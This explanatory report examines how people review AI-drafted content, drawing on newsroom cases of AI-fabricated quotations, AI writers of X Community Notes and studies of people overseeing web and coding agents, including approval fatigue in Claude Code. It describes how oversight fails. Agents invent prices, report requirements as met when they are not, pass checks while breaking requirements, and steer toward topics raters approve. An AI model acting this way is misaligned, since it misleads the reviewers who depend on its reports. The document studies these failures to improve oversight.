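Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, took the blame. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) gives his account. He was in bed with a fever and tried to use an experimental AI tool to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's post. The tool refused because the post discussed harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, then mistook a paraphrase in the output for Shambaugh's own words and didn't check it against the blog.

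Shambaugh had suggested a different cause on his blog, The Shamblog. The blog blocks AI scrapers, so he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made something up. If Edwards is right, the chatbot had the real text, so giving a model the source doesn't guarantee that words inside quotation marks come from it.

Ars Technica already had a written policy against unlabelled AI material, but nothing in the software stopped a reporter from breaking it by accident. Edwards said that his co-author had no part in the error. Harrison Dupré reports in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that the site closed its review by saying it had taken "the appropriate internal steps". It is still not public whether an editor compared the quotations with the blog before publication. An editor who read only the draft would have seen plausible, correctly punctuated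 sentences from a reporter who specialised in AI, but could have exposed the fabricated quotations in under a minute by searching the blog for a few of the words.

The New York Times made a similar mistake that spring. It printed an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, Canada's opposition leader, as a quotation and corrected it more than two weeks later, according to *AI in journalism*, a running list of such cases (Tobitt, 2026). WinBuzzer, a technology site, published invented quotations from the digital-rights group EFF. Its editor told EFF that he edited each article by hand and had already noticed that his AI tools made up quotations from EFF in particular. Warning reviewers about a known fault probably helps, but it can't be the only defence.

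### Reviewers who knew the story, and posts nobody seems to have finished reading

McClatchy, an American newspaper chain, uses software to rewrite its reporters' articles for different audiences, much as a posting agent turns an article into a LinkedIn post. In April 2026 the Sacramento Bee published a rewritten article about sexual assault allegations against a politician, in which one sentence mixed up the experiences of different women. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) reports that the journalists behind the original article had reviewed the new version, as company policy requires, and missed the mistake.

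No reviewer could have been better informed, and perhaps that was part of the trouble, because someone who knows what happened can easily read a muddled sentence as if it were correct. Another possible reason, raised in the CJR column, is that the rewriting gives reporters the extra job of looking for mistakes they would never have made themselves. McClatchy disputes part of this account. An executive said the journalists had confirmed that the article was factual, and that an editor changed the line because it was unclear which witness had made a statement.

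Reviewers can spot other faults without knowing anything about the subject. In July 2026 the British news site Bristol Live published a Facebook post that ended with a chatbot's offer to write alternative headlines. Anyone who read the post to the end would have seen the problem, as its readers did, so most likely nobody at Bristol Live had read the whole post before it went out. Two years earlier, a parade report in the Cody Enterprise, a Wyoming newspaper, had included a sentence explaining that its structure put the most important information first. The Enterprise's editor admitted that he had "failed to catch" AI copy and false quotations, as Fortune (2024) reported.

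### Checks that software can make first

Checks written in ordinary code could have caught many of these errors before a person saw the draft. The table lists what each check needs and where it stops working.

| Error | What the reviewer needed beside the draft | What software could do | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented towns | A list of real place names | Compare every label with the list | A real town in the wrong place, unless the list includes coordinates |
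| "Earn $10,300" | The formula for interest | Recalculate the interest from the deposit and the rate | A sum worded in a way the code doesn't recognise |
| Invented quotation | The original blog post | Search the post for the exact words | A real quotation taken out of context |
| Copied phrases | Other publishers' articles | Look for long runs of matching words | A close paraphrase |
| Mixed-up witnesses | The original article or the reporters' notes | Have a language model compare the versions and flag differences | Anything the model also misreads |
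| Chatbot's reply left in a post | Nothing | Search for stock phrases such as "Would you like me to" | A phrase nobody has listed |

For maps, it would be better still not to let an image model write the place names. The National Weather Service's *Montana County Warning Forecast Areas* (2024) shows real counties using the agency's own geographic data. AI could draw the background and ordinary code could place the labels from that data, so a forecaster would not have to check for invented towns.

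The quotation check collects every passage between quotation marks and searches for each one in a saved copy of the source, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation. If it finds no match, it holds the draft and shows the reviewer the closest passage in the source. The paraphrase of Shambaugh's post would have failed this check. If the program can't open the source, as might happen with a blog that blocks scrapers, it should mark the quotation as unchecked and hold the draft, because reporting "no problem found" would be untrue.

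At the aquarium, code could compare "Thursday at 3" with the events calendar. It could also check the days of the week for the Sacramento Bee, whose AI-made evening roundups have mixed them up. "Scientists have proved that octopuses dream" is harder to check because it contains no name, sum, date or quotation to look up. A second language model could compare the post with the article and detect that "might" has become "proved".

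The Weather Service already makes this kind of comparison when it translates warnings. Thirty-one of its offices use AI to help issue warnings in up to twelve languages. *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2026) explains that a second AI translates each warning back into English, and scoring software compares the result with the original and flags differences in meaning. If the English warning names the wrong town, the translation will repeat the error and still get a perfect score. The aquarium's comparison has the same weakness, because a post can match a false article exactly.

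Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues describe the scores as a way to see which languages and products need retraining, not as a reason to hold a translation back. That is defensible for a tornado warning, because a clumsy translation now is more useful than a good one in an hour. The aquarium's posts are not urgent, so its software can hold a post until the curator has looked at the flagged word.

Some tools also publish faster than people can read. MediaPost reports that Politico's AI summaries updated so quickly that editors could barely keep up, and that factual and spelling errors reached the home page. Automatic checks would help, but the site could also update the summaries less often.

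Automated checks can make reviewers less careful if the screen shows only a green tick. A curator who sees "facts checked" may assume that the program has checked whether the word "proved" is accurate, when it has only confirmed the day of the talk. A list of what the program checked, and against which source, would make it clearer what she still has to check herself.

### Why corrections can't give a catch rate

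The number of corrections an outlet publishes doesn't measure how well its reviewers catch errors. If a reviewer catches *c* faulty drafts and misses *m*, the catch rate is *c*/(*c* + *m*). Published corrections exclude everything in *c*, because those mistakes never went out, and include only the part of *m* that somebody later noticed and the publisher admitted.

Two aquariums could each publish two corrections in a year even if one curator catches 80% of faulty drafts and the other catches none. The first curator might receive 30 faulty drafts, fix 24 and miss six, of which readers notice two. The second might receive only two faulty drafts and approve both, and readers might notice both.

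CNET's figures are better than most because the company reviewed all the articles instead of waiting for complaints, but they still allow a wide range for the share of faulty drafts that editors caught. If the other 36 drafts had no faults when they reached the editors, the editors caught nothing. If all 77 drafts were faulty and the editors completely repaired 36, they caught 47%. The rate would be higher if the editors also threw away faulty drafts, but CNET published no count of those.

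Waiting for complaints can miss many errors. Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper executive, used AI to summarise reports for his newsletter and trusted the summaries. The journalist Menno van den Bos examined 53 of his posts and found fabricated quotations in 15, according to CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026). By Tobitt's account, Vandermeersch had already noticed AI-generated quotations in two articles in late 2025 and hadn't corrected them. The Sacramento Bee removed its muddled line without publishing a correction, so a count of corrections would miss that error too.

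Incident databases have the same limits and also depend on journalists. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1332* (2026) relies on three news reports for its record of the Missoula map. "Whata Bod" made a catchy headline, but a misspelled village name on a calm day might never make the news. The number of entries can rise because AI makes more mistakes or because reporters become more interested in them, and readers can't tell which from the count alone.

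In a much larger audit published in July 2026, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2026) ran a detector over 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers had published online in the summer of 2025. The detector classed about 9% as partly or fully AI-generated. These articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written ones to contain hallucinated claims (claims made up by AI). Any review the newspapers gave them evidently didn't bring them up to the standard of the rest. But the audit doesn't establish which articles an editor had approved, and AI use was more common at small local papers and on certain topics, which may account for some of the gap. The audit also covered only published articles, so it can't show how many faulty drafts editors had stopped.

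An organisation can estimate its own catch rate if it keeps the drafts. Suppose the aquarium's agent writes 156 posts in a year and the curator fixes factual errors in 24. A colleague then takes 44 of the other 132 at random, checks them against their sources and finds two errors. At that rate, all 132 would contain about six errors, giving an estimated catch rate of 24 out of 30, or 80%. Because this estimate rests on only two errors, the true rate could plausibly be 60% or 90%. Rechecking all 132 posts, at ten minutes each, would take the colleague about three working days and remove most of that uncertainty.

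## Community Notes on X: AI writers whose notes wait for human raters

Community Notes is a feature on X that places a short correction or explanation under a post that may mislead people. It began as Birdwatch in January 2021. Since September 2025, X has let AI accounts propose notes alongside human contributors, and AI now writes many of them. Only humans can vote on the notes, according to Young in *World's First AI Community Note*. A large group of volunteers does this, and X publishes their ratings for anyone to analyse.

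This evidence comes from a similar task, since a note is not an organisation's own post. But the pipeline is much like the aquarium's. A model finds material and writes a few sentences, which then wait for people's approval.

### From a disputed post to a proposed note

X users can request a note on a post they doubt, and AI writers receive feeds of these posts. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on X's Community Notes team, describe the system in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. In June 2026 the smallest feed, with the posts in greatest demand, averaged 428 posts a day. The largest had more than 24,000, including some where a user had only asked X's chatbot, Grok, whether the post was true.

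A new AI account starts on probation. Software checks its 50 most recent test notes for broken links, abuse and opinion before any contributor reads one. Of the 65 accounts that began this process, 32 later submitted notes for rating.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, describe an AI note writer they built at MIT. For each post, one model searches the web and X for evidence, and a second decides whether the post needs a note. The second model dropped 29% of posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and another 7% because the evidence was too thin. It writes notes for the remaining posts, and software then checks each note's links, length and tone.

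Contributors see the proposed note labeled as AI-generated. They rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful" and can select reasons for their rating, but they can't edit the note. In February 2026, X added a second type of note with a process closer to the edit option in LangChain's software. Grok writes a draft, and contributors rate it and suggest changes, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

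A note stays hidden from the public if too few people rate it, and most notes never get past this stage.

### How ratings become a decision

A simple vote would let the larger political camp publish whatever it liked. X instead looks for agreement between people who usually disagree, an approach called bridging. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the method when the company was still Twitter. Their model predicts the rating that a particular person will give a particular note:

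predicted rating = *μ* + *i*<sub>u</sub> + *i*<sub>n</sub> + *f*<sub>u</sub> × *f*<sub>n</sub>

- *μ* is the overall tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- *i*<sub>u</sub> is the rater's leniency. Someone who likes nearly every note has a high value.
- *i*<sub>n</sub> is the note's own helpfulness, after the model has allowed for everything else.
- *f*<sub>u</sub> and *f*<sub>n</sub> are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if the two are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

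The software has no data on anyone's politics. It uses only the ratings, coded as 1, 0.5 or 0, and searches for the values that best reproduce them. In practice, the viewpoint factor corresponds closely to the left–right political divide. X shows a note if *i*<sub>n</sub> reaches about 0.40 (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Auditing the Auditors*). The company has added other rules over the years, but this is still the core of the system.

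Suppose a post makes a false claim about fishing quotas, and two people propose notes. Let *μ* be 0.2, let every rater have a leniency of zero, and let the two political camps have viewpoints of +0.5 and −0.5. The first note is neutral, with a helpfulness of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0, so the model predicts a rating of 0.7 from both camps. The second note criticizes one political camp and has a helpfulness of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.8. The model predicts a rating of 0.9 from the camp that shares its viewpoint (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4) and 0.1 from the other (0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4).

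If nine in ten raters belong to the friendly camp, the partisan note will average 0.82 and the neutral one 0.70, so a vote would favour the partisan note. X's software shows the neutral note instead, because its score of 0.5 is above the threshold and the partisan note's 0.3 is below it.

A note's score also depends on how many ratings it has. When the software fits the model, it penalises large values, which pulls scores towards zero, more strongly for notes with few ratings. Suppose each rating of a note implies a score of 0.5 after the software adjusts for the rater. With *k* ratings and a penalty of *λ*, the fitted score is 0.5*k*/(*k* + *λ*). If *λ* is 2 (an invented figure), five ratings give a score of 0.36 and ten give 0.42. The raters' opinion is the same in both cases, but only the second score is high enough for the note to appear. Miller and colleagues put the effective minimum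 on X at about ten ratings for showing a note and about five for rejecting it.

### A field test by the builders of one writer

Li and Bakker tested their own AI writer on the live platform between November 2025 and January 2026. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They compared these with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

X showed 13.1% of the AI's notes and 18.0% of the human ones. But the comparison wasn't fair, because X gave posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, while a person could write a note immediately. On posts with both kinds of note, about two-thirds of the human notes came first. The human notes had a median of 51 ratings and the AI notes 22, and the scoring model gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

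Li and Bakker dealt with this in two ways. First, they analysed individual ratings rather than final decisions, using a statistical model that allowed for differences between raters and between notes. On the scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher among politically neutral raters and about the same among left-leaning ones. Among right-leaning raters, the advantage works out at only about 0.01. Li and Bakker describe the result as more positive ratings across the political spectrum. That is true on average but rather generous to the AI, because X's system rewards agreement between the two sides.

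Second, they kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a given post, then recalculated the scores. This left 13,721 ratings on 1,674 notes. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. The AI notes were also slightly more likely to reach the display threshold, but that difference could easily be due to chance. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties. The AI note was rated higher in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%.

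This method handles unequal exposure carefully, but someone who reads two notes on a post may judge the second by what they learned from the first, and nobody knows which they read first. The builders also evaluated their own system, although they published the code and X's data is public. Raters probably found a good AI writer's notes about as acceptable as those written by people on the same posts, and perhaps slightly more so.

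The AI did clearly worse than human writers at avoiding unnecessary notes. Among ratings that found some fault, 36.6% of those for AI notes included the complaint that the note wasn't needed, compared with 25.7% for human notes on the same posts. Often the AI note corrected a joke or an opinion as if it were a factual claim. In one case described by R Street, a policy institute, an AI note accurately placed a public figure at a conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had said there. An aquarium's reviewer should likewise expect drafts that are factually correct but not worth publishing.

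### What a published note costs in ratings

R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers the whole platform from September 2025 to March 2026. The report also argues against European-style moderation rules and state AI laws, so R Street has a political interest in the success of privately run AI moderation, but its figures come from X's public data. R Street counted 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts, which made up 7.4% of all notes and 13.9% of the notes that X showed.

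R Street also measured how much reviewing each shown note required, by dividing all the ratings a group's notes received, including those on notes that were not shown, by the number of notes shown. The result was 304 ratings per shown note for AI writers and 908 for human writers. R Street assumes that one rating takes a minute and a half, so each shown note took about 7.6 hours of volunteers' time for AI writers and almost 23 hours for human writers.

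X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes, which accounts for a factor of two in the threefold gap. The rest arises because AI notes received about 55 ratings on average and human notes about 81. AI notes may have received fewer ratings partly because of the late arrival that Li and Bakker identified, but this measure treats fewer ratings as greater efficiency. A note on a very popular post can also keep collecting ratings long after ten would have been enough, and the extra ratings make it look less efficient.

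The factor of two also needs care, because in Li and Bakker's data human notes were shown more often than AI ones. Li and Bakker counted only human notes on posts that their AI had also chosen, whereas R Street counted every human note on the platform, including those on posts that hardly anyone saw. R Street's "human" group also contains at least one apparent bot, because R Street identified AI writers by their official registration. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an unregistered account that had written over fifty thousand warnings about deceptive sites in a year. Much of the AI's lead in R Street's figures therefore probably comes from which posts it writes about rather than how well it writes.

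Newer figures from X show the same pattern. Miller and colleagues run an AI system called the Community Writer, which in June 2026 wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown, while using 22% of all ratings. Per shown note, it needed about a quarter as many ratings as all other writers combined. This is partly because it submits few of the notes it drafts. In the largest feed, it drafted notes for 76,787 posts but submitted notes for only 8,981. After submission, it checks for new ratings every minute. It can withdraw a note that looks likely to fail once the note has as few as three ratings.

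Even so, raters leave most notes undecided, including 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes in R Street's data. More raters would help with only some of these. R Street found that 7,040 AI notes, less than a third of the undecided ones, lacked ratings. A filter had blocked the rest because their support came mostly from one political side. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of all undecided notes in June had fewer than ten ratings, so a large minority had enough ratings but not enough agreement.

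R Street estimates that if people rated the 7,040 neglected notes, X would show about 6,200 of them. This is probably too high, because it assumes that raters would accept neglected notes at the same rate as notes that reached a decision, 88.8%. But notes that attract ratings tend to be on posts that many people care about, and raters may have skipped some of the others because they weren't worth showing. A writer can also raise its success rate by deleting notes that are about to fail, as the Community Writer does.

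Waiting for raters makes even a successful note less effective. R Street found that the median AI note that reached a decision took six hours, and the post was usually some hours old before an AI writer received it. Pfeffer and colleagues' view counts suggest that a typical post has had more than half of its first day's views by then. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which notes attached within 12 hours roughly halved reposts, while those attached after about 48 hours cut them by less than a tenth. An aquarium loses much less by waiting for approval of its own posts, because the error it wants to stop is still in its queue.

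### Who writes the notes now

In autumn 2025, CJR found that eight official AI accounts were writing between 5% and 10% of the notes the public saw each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of those notes, according to the news site Indicator. Its tracker, *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, shows a peak of 58.8% on 5 May, including notes that an AI began and people refined.

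Indicator described the people behind these accounts as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers, but Miller and colleagues reported in September that the largest writer belongs to X and uses several accounts. X's team stresses that its writer gets no special access and that contributors still decide what appears. Both points matter, but people who can only accept or refuse proposals have less control than people who write their own, and a company that drafts half of the published corrections has a good deal of influence over which false claims get corrected. R Street warned in the spring, before X's role was public, that a few large operators could introduce a consistent slant or leave a gap in corrections if they stopped.

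Humans still write notes on posts that AI writers miss. In June, 30% of posts with a shown note had no AI note. Another 42% had only AI notes, which Miller and colleagues take to mean that people saw the AI's note and were content with it. Some surely were, but the figures would be the same if others had never seen the post or had given up writing notes, as some may have.

The number of contributors was already a problem before AI writers arrived. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk* reported in October 2025 that only 29% of people who began writing notes in the first half of 2023 were still active two years later. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) lists AI writers among the factors that may affect participation but describes the effect as hard to quantify. R Street saw no sign up to March 2026 that AI writers were driving people out,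 since people kept writing 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month.

The latest figures suggest that AI notes have begun to replace some human ones, although Miller and colleagues describe them as an addition. They report that X was showing 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier. If the Community Writer still had its June share of 52%, everyone else's shown notes would have fallen by about 11% over the year (1.86 × 0.48 = 0.89). This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different months.

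If fewer people write notes, fewer may eventually rate them. New contributors earn the right to write notes by rating other people's notes well, and R Street considers that right the only meaningful reward X offers for rating. If an AI has usually written a note before a person can, the right is worth less, and fewer people may bother to earn it. A shrinking group of raters would then have to review a growing number of AI notes.

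### Does "helpful" mean accurate?

The scoring model measures whether people with different viewpoints like a note, not whether the note is true. Evidence that such agreement is a sign of accuracy has to come from outside the model, and some of it is good. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that judged 97% of them entirely accurate. Wojcik and colleagues ran a survey experiment in which notes chosen by the algorithm made readers less likely to agree with misleading claims. But both studies predate AI writers, and vaccines are a subject with plenty of authoritative sources.

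Raters have also stopped plain AI errors. CJR found that contributors rejected two notes written during Donald Trump's second term, one stating that his presidency had ended in January 2021 and the other calling him a private citizen.

Political variety among raters protects best against errors that one side would like to believe, and much less against errors that nobody notices. If a note claimed that scientists had proved that octopuses dream, and linked to a respectable article, raters on the left and right would probably both approve it. Adding more raters would help little if none of them opened the link.

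Rejection is an even weaker sign that a note is false. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, the builder of an AI writer that covers election rumours describes a false story about a politician's health that spread on X in 2026. People and bots proposed more than a hundred notes on the biggest posts about it, and about 2% had been accepted when the builder checked. The bot's own note had received five ratings. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found in simulations that the scoring system worked almost perfectly when every rater rated every note, but withheld more than 80% of helpful notes in a more realistic setting where raters differed widely in leniency.

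Rewarding agreement may also make raters less independent. In September 2022, Twitter began to score contributors on whether their ratings matched the final decision. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared behaviour before and after this change and found that the share of raters in the smaller political camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between a rating and the match of viewpoints dropped from 0.79 to 0.53. They conclude that people in the minority began to anticipate the majority's verdict. They may be right, but the correlation would drop in much the same way if raters had simply become fairer. Elon Musk also bought Twitter that October, which makes the before-and-after comparison hard to interpret.

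### What one reviewer can borrow from a crowd

X's raters are useful mainly because they differ from one another. An aquarium can get some of this benefit by having two people check each draft. Suppose the curator and a colleague each catch 80% of faulty drafts. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of faulty drafts get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss the same drafts, 20% still get through, as they would with one reader. The colleague should therefore come from another part of the aquarium.

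If only one person reviews the drafts, nobody can tell whether her approvals reflect good drafts or lenient standards. X's model uses other people's ratings of the same notes, so it can discount a "helpful" from someone who likes everything. The aquarium could get a similar comparison by having a colleague independently rate 20 of the curator's drafts now and then.

X also sets an AI writer's daily limit by how raters judged its recent notes. The writer's score is the share they accepted minus the share they rejected. A writer that scores 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% may submit 500. If raters reject eight of the last ten notes they decided on, the limit drops to two a day. An aquarium could do something similar by halving the number of drafts its agent may submit whenever the curator rejects three of the last five. A bad agent would then take up less of her time,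 whereas in most posting tools it takes up more.

A small team can also use R Street's measure by counting minutes of review instead of ratings. If the agent writes six drafts for three weekly slots and the curator spends ten minutes on each draft, review takes 20 minutes per published post. If software removes two weak drafts first, review time falls to about 13 minutes per post, or the curator can spend 15 minutes on each of the remaining four drafts and still finish in an hour.

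However, such a filter has to be judged on more than the curator's approval. The Community Writer uses one model trained on what contributors liked and another that predicts whether they will like a new note. Like the feedback mechanism in LangChain's agent, a filter trained this way on one curator's decisions would pick up her blind spots. It might also discard a cautious draft that she would have found dull. Her approval rate would still rise, so somebody should read a few of the discarded drafts every month.

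Approval targets can also change what an agent writes about. The election bot's builder found that raters often rejected notes on contested subjects, and X restricts writers whose notes rarely succeed. The bot therefore began writing about health as well, and its notes on harmless topics such as the causes of body odour did well. Under similar pressure, an aquarium's agent might keep offering facts about octopuses and never mention the harbour plan that visitors are asking about.

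The builder reads every note before it goes to the crowd, because the bot is still unreliable. This review can stop a false note before many people see it, which crowd rating can't do because raters have to see a draft to rate it. In October 2025, an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note that wrongly dated a new MSNBC video of a Boston protest to 2017. Indicator's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* had counted 174 accepted notes from this account, more than from any human. X's approval gate worked as designed, and raters never approved the note about Boston, but somebody took a screenshot and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that he later deleted. An aquarium that wants several people to comment on a draft should show it to them privately.

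## What experiments show about reviewers of AI agents

CNET's corrections and X's ratings can't show what share of faulty drafts reviewers caught, because nobody knows how many faulty drafts the reviewers saw. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving people work with known errors and counting how many they find. The studies that have done this used a web agent's answers, a coding agent's programs and requests to run commands, but not social-media posts.

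### Checking a web agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays a trace, which is a record of its steps with screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. The easiest, adding a pizza to an online shopping cart, went wrong in one of nine attempts. Another was to work out how much a family of four would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer.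 Another participant saw that the agent wasn't on the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

An invented ticket price is a silent error that could easily end up in a post, because "A family of four saves $90 with an annual pass" reads the same whether the prices came from the aquarium or the model made them up.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers with the help of three kinds of summary. They judged 39% of the wrong answers acceptable when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when it was a short text linked to evidence, and 65% when it was a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, so these figures are weak evidence of which kind works best.

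Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can take sensible steps and carry one of them out badly. For example, an agent might find an article, summarise it, check the events calendar and write a post, which is a reasonable process, but the post could still wrongly claim that scientists have proved that octopuses dream.

The third study compared the ordinary trace with a new interface that linked the checklist to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged two right and two wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy rose from 73% (35 of 48 judgements) with the ordinary trace to 77% (37 of 48) with the new interface. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with both interfaces. The whole gain came from two fewer rejections of right answers.

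Participants took about 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one when they caught an error. When they missed one, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new interface and 3.6 with the old. Both differences are uncertain because the study was small. If the rise in confidence is real, reviewers who miss an error might be less likely to ask a colleague.

The green ticks on the checklist may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand, but they ticked a requirement whenever the agent reported in its trace that it had met it, even if the report was false. A posting tool would have the same fault if it ticked "supported by the source" because the model that wrote the post reported that it was.

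It would be more useful to show the reviewer any evidence against the answer, and an agent's records often contain some. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The figures don't measure how human reviewers would respond to such evidence, but they suggest that software could often find the sentence a reviewer needs, such as the one containing "might" in the octopus article.

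### Programmers who were confident and wrong

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people who knew at least basic Python programming supervise a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and contained an error that made the automatic checks fail in two others. In the remaining two, it contained a silent error, which passed the checks but broke one of the task's requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

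Reviewers fixed 28 of 71 silent errors (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where the error remained, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Reviewers who missed errors had usually checked the agent's work. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

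Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks, but they examined something relevant to the requirements in only 40. In 35 they produced evidence that exposed the error, but in five of those they looked at the evidence without realising what it meant. They recognised the error in the other 30 and fixed it in 26 of those. They fixed two more errors without a targeted check.

A curator can make the same mistake. She might open the octopus article, confirm the researchers' names and university, and approve the post without checking whether the article supports the word "proved". Asking her "How sure were the researchers?" would probably help more than asking her to review the draft carefully.

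Knowledge of the subject seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This is a reason to prefer a reviewer for the octopus post who knows about animal behaviour over one who often uses ChatGPT.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they dealt with the silent error and 5.8 minutes on the others. People who found an error also had to spend time fixing it, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reviewing catches more errors.

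After participants saw how well they had done on three tasks, they fixed 18 of 35 silent errors, up from 10 of 36 in the first round. They were no more likely to do extra checks than before, but more of their checks addressed what could be wrong. Some of the improvement may have come from practice.

People also seemed more alert just after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct result came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it may not hold up. If it does, a curator who has just corrected an embarrassing draft will probably check the next draft more carefully than the one after it.

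### Shortcuts in everyday work

People in an experiment know they are being studied. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the same company, about how they supervise coding agents in their jobs. The study describes what people do when they have other work waiting, but it does not report what share of the agents' mistakes they catch.

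The developers set limits before giving an agent a task, planned the work with it and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched it while it ran. They therefore exercised much of their control before there was any code to read. The aquarium can similarly exclude a bad website before anyone writes a post.

Developers used four shortcuts when reviewing an agent's work. They took a good plan as a sign that the agent had done the work well, treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed, and tended to trust the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

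The last shortcut is the most worrying because it makes people least critical where they are least able to spot a mistake. An agency employee who handles posts for a bakery and a law firm will probably know when a post about bread is wrong, but may only be able to tell whether a legal post sounds like a lawyer wrote it.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That is fair for a large body of code, but it doesn't justify skimming a two-sentence post. Whenever the developers asked an agent to fix something, they also had to review the whole result again, because the agent might have changed other parts. The same problem applies to posts, so a curator who asks for a livelier ending should reread the beginning too.

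### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August. Anthropic suspects that many users click through without thinking, a habit it calls approval fatigue.

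The approval rate alone can't show whether users review requests carefully. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are dangerous. A careful user rejects all ten, along with 20 harmless requests that she finds unnecessary. A careless user rejects 30 at random without reading any. Both approve 97% of the requests, but the careless user will probably approve all ten dangerous ones.

If *e* is the share of requests that are faulty, *c* the catch rate and *w* the share of good requests that the reviewer wrongly rejects, then:

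approval rate = 1 − [*e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *w*]

If an aquarium's curator approves 97% of her agent's drafts, the agent may be excellent or she may not be reading them, because many combinations of *e*, *c* and *w* produce that approval rate.

Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently don't approve everything by reflex. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't measure how often users catch mistakes in plans. It does suggest that they pay more attention when there is an interesting decision to make.

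Some users stop approving individual actions. In an earlier Anthropic study reported by The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, 9% of the time compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving actions to watching them, which is often reasonable for unreleased code but not for public posts.

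Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to measure directly how often people catch dangerous requests. The testers thought they were in a general coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Just 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command.

The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with fatigue. Some of the drop might instead reflect differences between testers, since those who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner and may have been less careful from the start.

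An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in this result, because the article explains why it was making that check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose. But they were professionals, the commands were obviously dangerous, and more than six in seven approved them. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for major changes to live systems.

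An agency employee who reviews 50 drafts on a Monday afternoon should at least start with the posts that contain prices, health claims or named people.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

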